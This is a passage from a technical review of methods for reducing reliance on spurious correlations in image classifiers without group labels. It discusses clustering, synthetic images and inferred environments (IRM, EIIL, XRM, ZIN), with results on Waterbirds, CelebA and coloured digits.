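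About 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on land. If the clusters group the birds by pose, and swimming and flying birds have the same mix of backgrounds, every π_k is 5%. Then s is also 5%, and reweighting doesn't change the correlation. If there are two clusters and one holds exactly the waterbirds on land, s is 50%. If there are eight clusters and only one is a pure minority cluster, s is 12.5%. So the clusters have to be pure, and enough of them have to belong to the minority. When clusters are based on pose, a method that favours rare clusters will also put much of its weight on a few oddly posed birds.

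### Clustering the features of an ERM network

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, proposed GEORGE for classes that contain unlabelled subclasses. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Take the encoder's vector for each training image and compress it to a few dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster the compressed vectors within each class.
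4. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

GEORGE works well when the attribute dominates the image. On handwritten digits in five classes, where 99.5% of each class has the same colour, Garg and colleagues list a WGA of 76.4% for GEORGE, 78.5% for Group DRO with the true labels and zero for ERM. GEORGE also helped with the rare eights that the neural classification tree had failed to isolate, reaching 95.7%, about two points more than ERM and the tree, because an eight looks like other eights whether or not the first network classifies it correctly. It did worse on photographs, with a WGA of 76.2% on Waterbirds and only 53.7% on CelebA.

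Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, also cluster the features of an ERM network, but they train it for 100 epochs first and replace Group DRO with a weight for each cluster. They use k-means, which assigns every vector to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles, with K = 8. An image in cluster k then has the weight

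$$\omega_k=\frac{L_k}{N_k}$$

where N_k is the size of the cluster and L_k is the mean loss of the new network on it. The method updates L_k as a moving average during training. Multiplying the weight by the number of images shows that the cluster as a whole has a weight of L_k, whatever its size. For example, a cluster of 1,000 images with a mean loss of 1.0 has ten times the total weight of a cluster of 20,000 images with a mean loss of 0.1.

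This also makes sense of the main ablation, in which Seo and colleagues removed each factor in turn on CelebA:

| Weight of one image | Total weight of its cluster | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | N_k | 41.0% |
| L_k | N_k L_k | 57.4% |
| 1/N_k | 1 | 76.6% |
| L_k/N_k | L_k | 82.5% |

When clusters are weighted by loss alone, large ones still dominate. In the example above, the cluster of 20,000 would keep twice the total weight of the smaller one despite its low loss. Seo and colleagues liken this version to GEORGE, but the comparison is loose. GEORGE uses group DRO, which multiplies its weights by each group's mean loss, a quantity already normalized for group size.

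The number of clusters mattered little once there were at least four. Seo and colleagues also predicted more than 20 facial attributes other than hair colour, with gender as the spurious attribute each time. Average WGA was 69.8% with clusters, 39.9% with ERM and 69.7% with Group DRO using true labels. On individual attributes, the clusters and Group DRO differed widely in both directions. For heavy makeup the clusters gave 39.8% and Group DRO 21.4%, while for arched eyebrows the clusters gave 54.4% and Group DRO 69.4%. On Waterbirds, with a smaller network than most other papers use, the clusters gave 71.4% and Group DRO 80.8%.

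### Clustering heatmaps

An encoder's features may describe much that has no influence on the prediction, and this can pull clusters away from the spurious attribute. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, therefore cluster heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. They compute them by *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each neuron l distributes its relevance R_l over the neurons k that feed into it:

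$$R_k=\sum_l \frac{z_{kl}}{z_l+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_l)}\,R_l$$

Here z_kl is the contribution of neuron k to neuron l, z_l is the sum of all contributions to l, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive about 0.6 and 0.2. At the input layer, every pixel has a relevance.

ExMap shrinks the heatmaps and groups them by *spectral clustering*, which links similar heatmaps in a graph and cuts the graph where the links are weak. It chooses the number of clusters from the largest gap among the ten smallest eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph. Chakraborty and colleagues cluster both classes together, which worked better for them than clustering each class separately. They then combine every cluster with every class to get pseudo-groups, which can replace the group labels in any method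 that needs them. Their best results come from deep feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer on equal numbers of validation images from each group.

The most informative ablation changes what the algorithm clusters and keeps the refitting step the same. The supplement to *ExMap* gives these WGAs over five runs:

| Dataset | ERM | Clusters of features | Clusters of heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
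| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Coloured digits | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% |

The heatmaps did better each time, but by only about one point. The Waterbirds result is also weak evidence about the value of either kind of cluster, because ExMap infers its pseudo-groups on the validation set, whose backgrounds are balanced by design. Even a random subset of those images would break the link between background and class. CelebA is the better test, because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men, about the same share as in training.

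The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference. Chakraborty and colleagues found the method less reliable on photographs with people or other birds around the bird being classified, where relevance spreads over several objects.

### Why GEORGE failed on CelebA

On CelebA, GEORGE reached 53.7%, ExMap 84.4%, and the classification tree of Garg and colleagues 86.1%. Clustering an ERM network's features may not be the reason for GEORGE's lower score.

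There is some evidence for that. When Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that best matched blond men, only 14% of its images showed blond men, though this was more than double their share of the blond class. If the rest of the cluster were blond women, and the error rates were those Liu and colleagues found for ERM, 53% for blond men and 11% for blond women, the cluster's error would be 17%. Group DRO responds to the average over a cluster, so errors on half the blond men would have little effect on training. Sohoni and colleagues then clustered vectors from BiT, an encoder pretrained on a large general collection of images. The share of blond men in the best cluster rose to 93%, and the same calculation then gives an error of 50%. WGA rose to 87.3%, still using Group DRO for training.

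One plausible reason for the difference is that ERM training draws images of the same class together and discards details that don't help to tell the classes apart. Gender never changes which hair colour is more likely in CelebA, so it is less useful to a hair classifier than the background is to a bird classifier. BiT had not been trained on hair colour, so this effect would not have merged blond men with blond women.

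Changing the training method can also help. In the table above, clusters of ERM features gave 83.3% once deep feature reweighting replaced Group DRO, so the heatmaps account for only 1.1 of the 30.7 points. Seo and colleagues reached 82.5% with k-means on ERM features too. Both methods give small clusters much more influence than ERM does, and ExMap's equal sampling from every pseudo-group also makes the classes equally common. The benchmark of Yang and colleagues showed that class balancing alone helps a great deal on CelebA. It would do so even if the clusters were random. Refitting on validation images has a further advantage over Group DRO on the training set, where a large network can memorize the blond men and leave no loss to correct. A comparison with random clusters of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from the clusters.

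### Clustering parts of images

A single vector for a whole image has to represent the bird and the forest together. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, split the image before clustering it. Their method, CoBalT, borrows from *object-centric learning*, which trains networks to divide a scene into objects without labels. It works in two stages, and the first runs as follows:

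1. An encoder turns each small patch of the image into a vector.
2. Four *slots* compete for the patches. Each patch divides its attention among the slots, with shares that sum to one, and a slot's vector is the weighted sum of the patches it attracts. On Waterbirds, slots settle on parts of the bird, trees or water.
3. Each slot's vector goes to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of *concepts*. An image with a bird in front of trees therefore belongs to several clusters at once.

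Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive differently cropped and altered versions of each image. The student learns to predict the slots and concepts that the teacher assigns, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. A contrastive loss keeps the slots distinct.

The second stage trains an ordinary classifier on a different mix of images. For each training example, CoBalT picks a concept c with equal probability, then a class y within it, then an image. With T_{c,y} for the set of images that have concept c and class y, the probability of the class is

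$$p_{c,y}=\frac{|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}|T_{c,y'}|^{-\lambda}}$$

Suppose one concept matched the land backgrounds of Waterbirds exactly, with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. At λ = 1, the formula gives a 98% chance of drawing a waterbird. This reverses the original imbalance, although Arefin and colleagues say they aim to represent classes evenly. The reversal may still be useful, because draws that start from a concept such as a beak leave the background as closely tied to the class as before, and the overcorrected draws can offset this. Arefin and colleagues raise λ to 2 where the clusters are poorly separated, as on Waterbirds.

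CoBalT reached a WGA of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, using the groups it inferred to decide when to stop training. On CelebA, WGA was 74.4% with a dictionary of 4 concepts and between 86.7% and 88.3% with 8, 12 or 16. On Waterbirds, too many slots lowered WGA because they split birds and backgrounds into small fragments.

Its premise is narrower than GEORGE's, since the spurious attribute must occupy a different part of the image from the core feature. A forest background does, but the colour of a digit covers the same pixels as its shape, and Arefin and colleagues suspect that this limits the method on coloured digits and on CelebA. They also tested it on ImageNet-9, which has nine object classes and test images with altered backgrounds. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ERM, at 80.1% versus 79.2% when backgrounds came from random other images and 90.0% versus 88.5% when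 there was no background.

### Filling rare clusters with synthetic images

All these methods reuse the same few minority images more often, and a network can memorize a set as small as the 56 waterbirds on land. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates new images instead. It starts from the features of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, and clusters them within each class by *affinity propagation*, which picks certain images as exemplars and assigns every other image to one of them. The algorithm takes the similarity of each pair of images, defined as the negative squared distance between their feature vectors, and repeatedly updates two scores for each pair. The responsibility r(i,k) measures how well image k would represent image i compared with other candidates, and the availability a(i,k) measures how much support k has from other images. Image i joins the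 exemplar with the highest r + a. The number of clusters follows from the similarities and doesn't have to be set directly. CelebA is too large for a table of all pairs, so *SAGE* clusters up to 10,000 varied images per class and assigns the rest to the nearest exemplar.

The remaining steps turn the clusters into training data:

1. Give each cluster its own token, an artificial word whose meaning the text encoder has yet to learn.
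2. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text by removing noise step by step, on the real training images. The prompt for each image names its class and its cluster's token. Most of the model stays frozen, and only the new tokens and a small set of added weights change.
3. Merge tokens of the same class whose learned meanings are nearly the same.
4. Generate as many synthetic images as there are real ones, mostly from rare clusters, and train a classifier with ERM on both.
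5. Generate a second, smaller set with equally many images for each merged group of tokens, and retrain the last layer on it.

In step 4, token k in merged group G_m has the probability

$$P(k)=\frac{1}{|G_m|}\cdot\frac{N(G_m)^{-1}}{\sum_{G'}N(G')^{-1}}$$

where |G_m| is the number of tokens in the merged group and N(G_m) the number of real images behind them. The merging matters because affinity propagation can cut one common kind of image into many small clusters. Suppose it splits 1,000 similar landbirds on land into ten clusters of 100 and leaves 50 landbirds on water in a single cluster. Without merging, the common kind would receive 83% of the synthetic images, since each of its ten clusters looks fairly rare. With merging it receives 5%.

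The ablations separate the two uses of synthetic images. They cover Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the training photos show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test photos show both animals with shelves.

| WGA | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on real images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| ERM, with generic synthetic images added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
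| ERM, with images from rare clusters added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real training images, last layer retrained on synthetic set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Real training images, last layer retrained on real balanced set | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Adding images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion did not help, so the clusters do contribute. But on CelebA, retraining the last layer on the synthetic set accounts for 38 of the 41 points that the full method gains over ERM. The last step also mattered more than the source of the clusters in the comparison of GEORGE and ExMap.

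The synthetic set appears to beat a real balanced one by 20 points on CelebA, but Luo and colleagues drew the real set once and retrained once, without the repeated draws and weight penalty that deep feature reweighting normally uses. They quote 88.3% for the normal procedure. The fourth row also shows the best of three sizes for the synthetic set. On MetaShift, the other two sizes gave 62.6% and 68.5%, and a user without group labels would have trouble choosing the best size.

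To see whether the clusters follow the spurious attributes, Luo and colleagues clustered the training and validation images together and measured *purity*, the share of images whose attribute is the most common one in their cluster. Purity needs a baseline, because a class in which one background prevails has high purity before anyone splits it. The last column gives this baseline, calculated from the group sizes:

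| Dataset | Clusters | Purity | Purity with each class as one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The clusters on CelebA clearly separate men from women, but the overall purity of 98.2% doesn't show whether they also separate blond men from blond women. It leaves about 3,300 images in clusters where the other gender is the majority, and the combined data has only 1,569 blond men, so all of them could be among those images. The high WGA makes this unlikely, but a purity for the blond class alone would have settled it. The evidence is more direct for Waterbirds, where two tokens, each from a cluster of 25 images, generate landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

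On MetaShift, SAGE raised WGA by 15 points even though the clusters match the objects only loosely. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting. Because they clustered cats and dogs separately, differences within a species, such as breed, are more likely to have competed with the background than the visible differences between species, which they suggest as the cause. More varied images of each animal may help even when the clusters have little to do with the spurious attribute. The result also depends on what CLIP and Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images, since captions often mention a person's gender or the setting of a photo.

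### Several spurious cues at once

Real photographs often have more than one spurious attribute, and a method that removes the influence of one can increase reliance on another. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars in 2023 to test for this. Its two classes are urban and country cars. Each car appears against a city or countryside background, next to an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, or a rural one, such as a cow. The combinations of class, background and object make eight groups. If the background and the object each match the class in 95% of images, independently of each other, both mismatch it in only 10 of the 4,000 images in a class, and an algorithm that clusters whole images would have to find those 10.

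Chakraborty and colleagues tested ExMap on each cue separately by merging the eight groups into four. With groups based on the background, WGA was 71.4% for heatmaps, 69.1% for features and 55.6% for ERM. With groups based on the object, it was 79.2%, 76.9% and 50.8%. Heatmaps beat features by 2.3 points in both cases, a larger lead than on the other datasets. However, merging makes the test easier, because accuracy on urban cars in the countryside becomes an average over cars with a fireplug, which helps the model, and cars with a cow, which misleads it.

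Arefin and colleagues kept both cues. CoBalT reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 76.9% for SPARE, which also relies on clusters, and at most 55.8% for LfF, JTT and EIIL, which start from a biased reference model. Unlike SPARE, CoBalT did not use group labels on the validation images, but its lead over SPARE is about as large as the variation between its own runs.

The sampling formula suggests why clustering parts should suit this problem. Suppose the concepts matched the two backgrounds and the two kinds of object exactly, with the 95% correlations assumed above and λ = 1. In draws that start from a background concept, the background would fit the class only 5% of the time, while the object would fit it 95% of the time. In draws that start from an object concept, these rates would be reversed. Over all draws, each cue would fit the class half the time, and the two cues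 together would not predict it. CoBalT would achieve this balance without having to find the ten images in which neither cue fits the class.

Whole-image clusters can also handle several attributes, at least on average. Seo and colleagues trained one network per task on CelebA and evaluated it on groups defined by gender, alone or together with another attribute such as heavy makeup or age. For recognizing blond hair, accuracy averaged over the groups was 90.8%, compared with 87.8% for Group DRO, which they retrained with the correct labels for each set of attributes. For recognizing blurry photos, the averages were 88.4% and 82.7%. Such averages can stay high even when accuracy on the rarest combination is poor.

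## Inferred environments and the limits of inference without labels

An *environment* is a part of the training data in which the link between attribute and class is stronger or weaker than in another part. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between pasture and class differs between the two sets, while cows have the same shape in both. A learner that compares the sets could therefore work out which feature is spurious.

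Environments differ from both groups and clusters. An environment can contain all the groups, in its own proportions, whereas a single group has only one class and one background, so the correlation between them can't be measured within it. Two clusters may or may not differ in how strongly background correlates with class. The most useful environments for Waterbirds would be one containing all the images whose background matches the class and another containing the rest. Splitting each environment by class gives the original four groups.

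### Invariant risk minimization

The method of Arjovsky and colleagues, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), looks for an encoder Φ whose features support one last layer w that is the best possible in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here R^e is the mean loss in environment e. Checking the constraint exactly would mean fitting a new last layer for each environment after every change to the encoder. The practical version lets Φ produce the class scores directly, multiplies them by a number w fixed at 1, and penalizes the encoder if changing w would reduce the loss in any environment:

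$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. The colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set. A classifier that uses only colour and is 85% confident matches the average accuracy across the training environments. But it is underconfident in the 90% environment, where the gradient with respect to w is about −0.087, and overconfident in the 80% environment, where the gradient is about +0.087. A classifier that uses only shape and is 75% confident has a gradient of zero in both. The colour classifier has the lower loss, but the shape classifier has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about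 19.

Group DRO would not reject colour if it used these two environments as its groups, because even in the worse environment colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, which is more often than shape does. IRM can reject colour because it responds to the change in colour's accuracy between environments.

The spurious link must vary between the inferred environments, which rules out random splits, and the link between core feature and class must stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable one. Their guarantee for linear models needs more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the encoder. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is more than 100 environments, although two were enough in their experiments.

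Even with a good partition, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable relationship on very simple problems and then do worse than ERM on new environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear classifier that has almost no IRM penalty and matches the ideal classifier on nearly all training data, but behaves like ERM on inputs far from that data. For this reason, several of the methods below use their inferred environments with Group DRO instead, usually after combining them with the classes.

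### EIIL: the split that a reference model handles worst

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), turn the IRM penalty around. IRM takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a small penalty. EIIL first takes a model as given and looks for the environments that make its penalty large:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
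2. Give each training image i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, and adjust these probabilities to maximize the gradient penalty.
3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or Group DRO.

With two classes, it is possible to work out what step 2 looks for. Let m_i be the reference model's score for the correct class of image i minus its score for the other class. The image then contributes

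$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log\!\left(1+e^{-w m_i}\right)\Big|_{w=1}=-\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}$$

to the gradient. This is negative for every correctly classified image and positive for every misclassified one. Mixing the two kinds makes the contributions cancel, so the penalty is largest when one environment holds all the errors and the other holds all the correct predictions. With two classes, EIIL's ideal split is therefore the same as the split behind the error set of Just Train Twice, though an optimizer stopped early will not reach it exactly. With more classes, a narrow miss can count as a correct prediction. This may be one reason why EIIL did better than Just Train Twice on the four classes of SpuCoSun.

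Like Just Train Twice, EIIL needs a reference model that still makes errors, and Creager and colleagues found that partly trained models worked better on Waterbirds.

On the coloured digits, a reference model trained with ERM relies almost entirely on colour. Ideally, EIIL then splits the data into one environment where colour always matches the label and another where it never does. These differ much more than the original environments, where colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. IRM reached a test accuracy of 68.4% with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones. Label noise limits any classifier to 75%.

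Creager and colleagues then varied the label noise. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed while ERM did well. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was programmed to use only colour. EIIL thus relies on a reference model that follows the spurious attribute, as well as on images and class labels. Where Creager and colleagues tuned settings, they also used worst-group accuracy on validation data.

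### XRM: mistakes on images that a network has not seen

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid the problem of memorized training images by judging each image with a network that did not train on it. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), works as follows:

1. Split the training images at random into two halves, and train one of two twin networks on each half, with both classes weighted equally.
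2. At every step, let each twin also classify the images in the other half.
3. If a twin confidently predicts a different class from the label, change the label to the predicted class with the probability given below. The other twin then trains on the changed label.
4. After training, put an image in the "mistake" environment if either twin misclassifies it according to its original label, and in the other environment if both classify it correctly.

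With C classes and a probability p for the predicted class, the probability of changing the label is

$$\left(p-\frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

For two classes, the probability of changing the label is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence of the prediction. A prediction with 95% confidence changes the label nine times in ten, and one with 55% confidence only one time in ten. The networks therefore change few labels at the start, when their predictions are close to chance.

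Suppose one twin has learned to rely on the background and is given an image of a duck in a forest from the other twin's half of the data. It predicts "landbird", the label changes to match, and the other twin now trains on an image whose background fits its label. Each change makes the background a better predictor for both networks. This is intended, because ordinary training classifies roughly half of the minority images correctly, so dividing images by its errors would leave minority images in both environments. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed either the label changes or the separate halves, the method no longer worked well.

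On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels were in the two minority groups. The equal class weights probably help, because they counteract the bias towards landbirds seen in Just Train Twice. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end of training, so XRM needs no group labels for tuning either. XRM can also divide the validation images in the same way. Group DRO did about as well on Waterbirds and CelebA with XRM's environments as with human group labels. Besides images and class labels, XRM relies on the assumption that a confident mistake on an unseen image comes from a spurious attribute.

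### GIC: comparison with a second dataset

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier that outputs a guess ŷ_s at the spurious attribute, with two aims. In the training data the guess should go with the class y, and this link should change in the comparison data:

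$$\max\; I(y;\hat y_s)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\big)$$

The mutual information I measures how much the guess reveals about the class, KL measures how much two distributions differ, and γ balances the terms. In Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with about 22% in the balanced validation set. A guess based on the background therefore scores well on the second term, while a guess based on the bird scores zero because the bird determines the class in both sets.

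If the comparison data has no class labels, GIC compares the features of images with the same predicted class. If there is no second dataset, Han and Zou build one from the training data by sampling misclassified and correctly classified images at different rates. The difference between the datasets then comes from a reference model's errors, so GIC depends on the same premise as Just Train Twice.

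Han and Zou point out that if both datasets have the same group proportions, the second term gives no information and GIC reduces to ordinary ERM. The proportions are nearly the same in CelebA, yet GIC did well there. Han and Zou combined its pseudo-groups with selective mixup, which trains on blends of images that share a class but differ in the attribute, or the reverse. WGA was 89.4% with GIC's groups, 80.6% with groups inferred from ERM, and 89.3% with true group labels. It is unclear how comparing two such similar datasets could have produced the gain over ERM's groups.

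The training method also affected WGA. Group DRO with GIC's groups reached 82.1% on CelebA and 80.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.3% on Waterbirds for mixup. Of GIC's gender errors, 91.7% were short-haired women classified as men. Such errors add blond women to the pseudo-group for blond men, which hurts methods that resample groups. Han and Zou argue that these errors help mixup, because blending in a short-haired woman removes long hair as a cue more reliably than blending in a long-haired man.

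GIC gets its extra information from the difference between two datasets. Han and Zou also used group labels on the validation images to decide when to stop training. On Waterbirds, GIC also benefits from the balanced backgrounds of the validation set.

### AGRO: a network that looks for the hardest groups

The methods so far fix the environments before they train the final classifier. In *AGRO*, Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) let the two develop together. A small network, the *grouper*, gives each image a probability of belonging to each of several groups. It is trained to make the worst group loss as high as possible, while the classifier with parameters θ is trained to make it as low as possible:

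$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \max_{q\in Q(\phi)}\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta,\phi),\qquad Q(\phi)=\Big\{q:\ q_g\le \frac{p_g(\phi)}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

Here φ stands for the grouper's parameters, L_g is the mean loss in group g, q_g is the group's weight and p_g is its share of the data. The limit on q_g prevents a few very difficult images from dominating training. With α = 0.2, a group with 1% of the images can have at most 5% of the weight. Training alternates between the two networks, keeping one fixed while updating the other.

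An unrestricted grouper would group together the images with the highest loss, including mislabelled ones. AGRO restricts the grouper to a small network whose inputs are the class label, features from before and after training on the task, and predictions from ERM models that were not trained on the image. Images with similar inputs therefore tend to get similar group assignments. A randomly initialized grouper can put every image in one group, which reduces AGRO to ERM, so Paranjape and colleagues initialize it from clusters based on features, labels and errors.

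AGRO selected models by accuracy on the groups it discovered and used no group labels at any stage. On CelebA, its accuracy for blond men was 69.2%, compared with 39.6% for ERM, 75.8% for Just Train Twice and 86.8% for Group DRO with true labels. On Waterbirds, ERM already classified 90.2% of waterbirds on land correctly, because all methods started from a large pretrained encoder, and AGRO raised this to 96.2%. In place of group labels, AGRO thus relies on what the encoder learned from other images and on the assumption that images misclassified for the same reason have similar features.

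### Two worlds with the same data

All four methods add something to the images and class labels. They have to, because the same images and labels can come from tasks with different spurious attributes. Suppose two people each provide the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds with the labels "water" and "land". The first labelled the birds by type and then pasted most of them onto matching backgrounds. The second wanted to classify landscapes, so she took her labels from location tags, 240 of which were wrong, and then pasted in a bird to match each tag. In her data the background defines the class, the bird is the spurious attribute, and the 240 conflicting images have wrong labels.

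1. An algorithm that receives only images and class labels gets exactly the same input from both people.
2. It therefore returns the same classifier to both or, if it involves chance, the same range of classifiers with the same probabilities.
3. For a new picture of a duck in a forest, the correct answer is "water" for the first person and "land" for the second.
4. The classifier's accuracies on such pictures, measured once for each person, therefore add up to 100%. If it is 90% accurate for the first person, it is 10% accurate for the second, so its WGA cannot be above 50% for both.

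Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a general version. They assume that the class depends on *invariant features*, which are its direct causes, and on independent noise. They also assume that the image is a mixture of invariant and spurious features from which both could in principle be recovered. Under these conditions, for any process that generates images and labels pooled from several environments, a second process has different invariant features, at least one of which is spurious in the first. Both processes produce the same joint distribution of images and labels, so no amount of pooled data is enough to distinguish them.

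They also built such a pair from coloured digits. In the pooled training data of both versions, shape fits the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. In one version shape determines the label, and colour fits it 80% and 90% of the time in the two environments. In the other version colour determines the label, and shape fits it 80% and 70% of the time. In each test set, the spurious feature fits the label only 10% of the time. The test accuracies were:

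| Method | Knows the environments | Shape defines the class | Colour defines the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well in both columns. The other methods could not have done so with any settings. A classifier that follows shape on a fraction b of the images where shape and colour point to different classes has an accuracy of at most 0.25 + 0.65b in the first column and 0.90 − 0.75b in the second. The best compromise gives about 55% in both.

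In Waterbirds, the bird fits nearly every label, while the background fits only 95% of them. If the background determined the label, 240 labels would have to be wrong. Assuming that labels are almost never wrong, the data therefore support the bird over the background, and the impossibility result isn't the main obstacle on this dataset. ERM fails there because of the order in which networks learn features, not because the data lack the information. On the coloured digits, both features fit the label imperfectly, and we cannot tell from the pooled data which one is spurious.

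### What the extra information must provide

Lin and colleagues propose to add a variable Z that is recorded with each image, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that sorts images into K environments using only Z, and trains the classifier against it:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

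R is the loss on all images and R_k is the loss in environment k. The bracket measures how much a last layer ω_k fitted only to environment k would improve on the shared last layer ω. ZIN searches for the sorting of images into environments that maximizes this improvement, and for an encoder that leaves little improvement possible under any sorting.

It finds the invariant features X_v under two conditions, where H(Y | ·) is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the listed variables are known:

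- **Invariance is preserved.** H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the invariant features are known, Z must not reveal anything more about the class.
- **Spurious features can be distinguished.** For every spurious feature X_s there is some ρ for which H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) is at least a fixed positive number. The link between that feature and the class must vary with Z.

For bird photographs, location could meet both conditions, because a duck is a waterbird everywhere but the share of ducks photographed on water varies by place. The first condition would fail if people in different regions classified herons differently. Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary and sufficient under some further assumptions, such as that every feature adds information of its own. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and some linear encoders, but not deep networks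 in general.

One experiment tested ZIN on recognizing smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. Worst test accuracy was 47.6% both with ERM and with ZIN when Z was a single other facial attribute. ZIN's accuracy rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which a smile may make more visible, and that would violate the first condition. If an image set lacks attribute annotations, someone would need to add them, which takes at least as much work as adding group labels.

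Lin and colleagues show that constructing Z from the images and class labels themselves breaks the first condition, and they name EIIL as an example. If ρ can depend on the class, it can put each class in its own environment, and even the core feature then seems unstable. Creager and colleagues noticed this in a variant of EIIL that measures invariance directly, where a split by class gets the highest possible score, although other splits score equally well.

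A milder form of the problem arises even with the split that EIIL is meant to find. Suppose it divides CelebA into images that fit the pattern "blond women, non-blond men" and images that don't. Blond people make up 25% of the first environment and 2% of the second. If hair shade depends only on the class, the odds that a person with hair of an ambiguous shade is labelled blond are about 18 times as high in the first environment as in the second. A method like IRM would therefore penalize using hair shade. The problem disappears when the core feature determines the class without error, because there is then no uncertainty for a split to reduce. This again makes Waterbirds an easier case than the coloured digits.

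### When an added assumption picks the wrong feature

Lin and colleagues accept that methods without environment labels often work, but attribute this to assumptions built into the algorithms and ask researchers to state them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *ProME*, and assume for their own method that images close to the average of the wrong class conflict with the spurious attribute. An assumption that holds for most photographs can still fail on a particular dataset, so it helps to know how each one fails.

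**Simplicity.** Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, EIIL and XRM assume that a network learns the spurious attribute first. They pick the wrong feature when the core feature is the easier one, as when the task is to classify landscapes and the birds are incidental. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM with Group DRO on four versions of the coloured digits. The first two rows of the table have the same pooled training data, and so do the last two:

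| Shape fits label | Colour fits label | Feature that defines the class | ERM | XRM | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| 85% | 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| 85% | 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM beat ERM whenever shape defined the class and lost to it whenever colour did. The exact numbers should be treated with caution, because no single classifier could score this high on both versions of a pair. Something other than the pooled images must have differed between the runs, perhaps the data used to choose settings.

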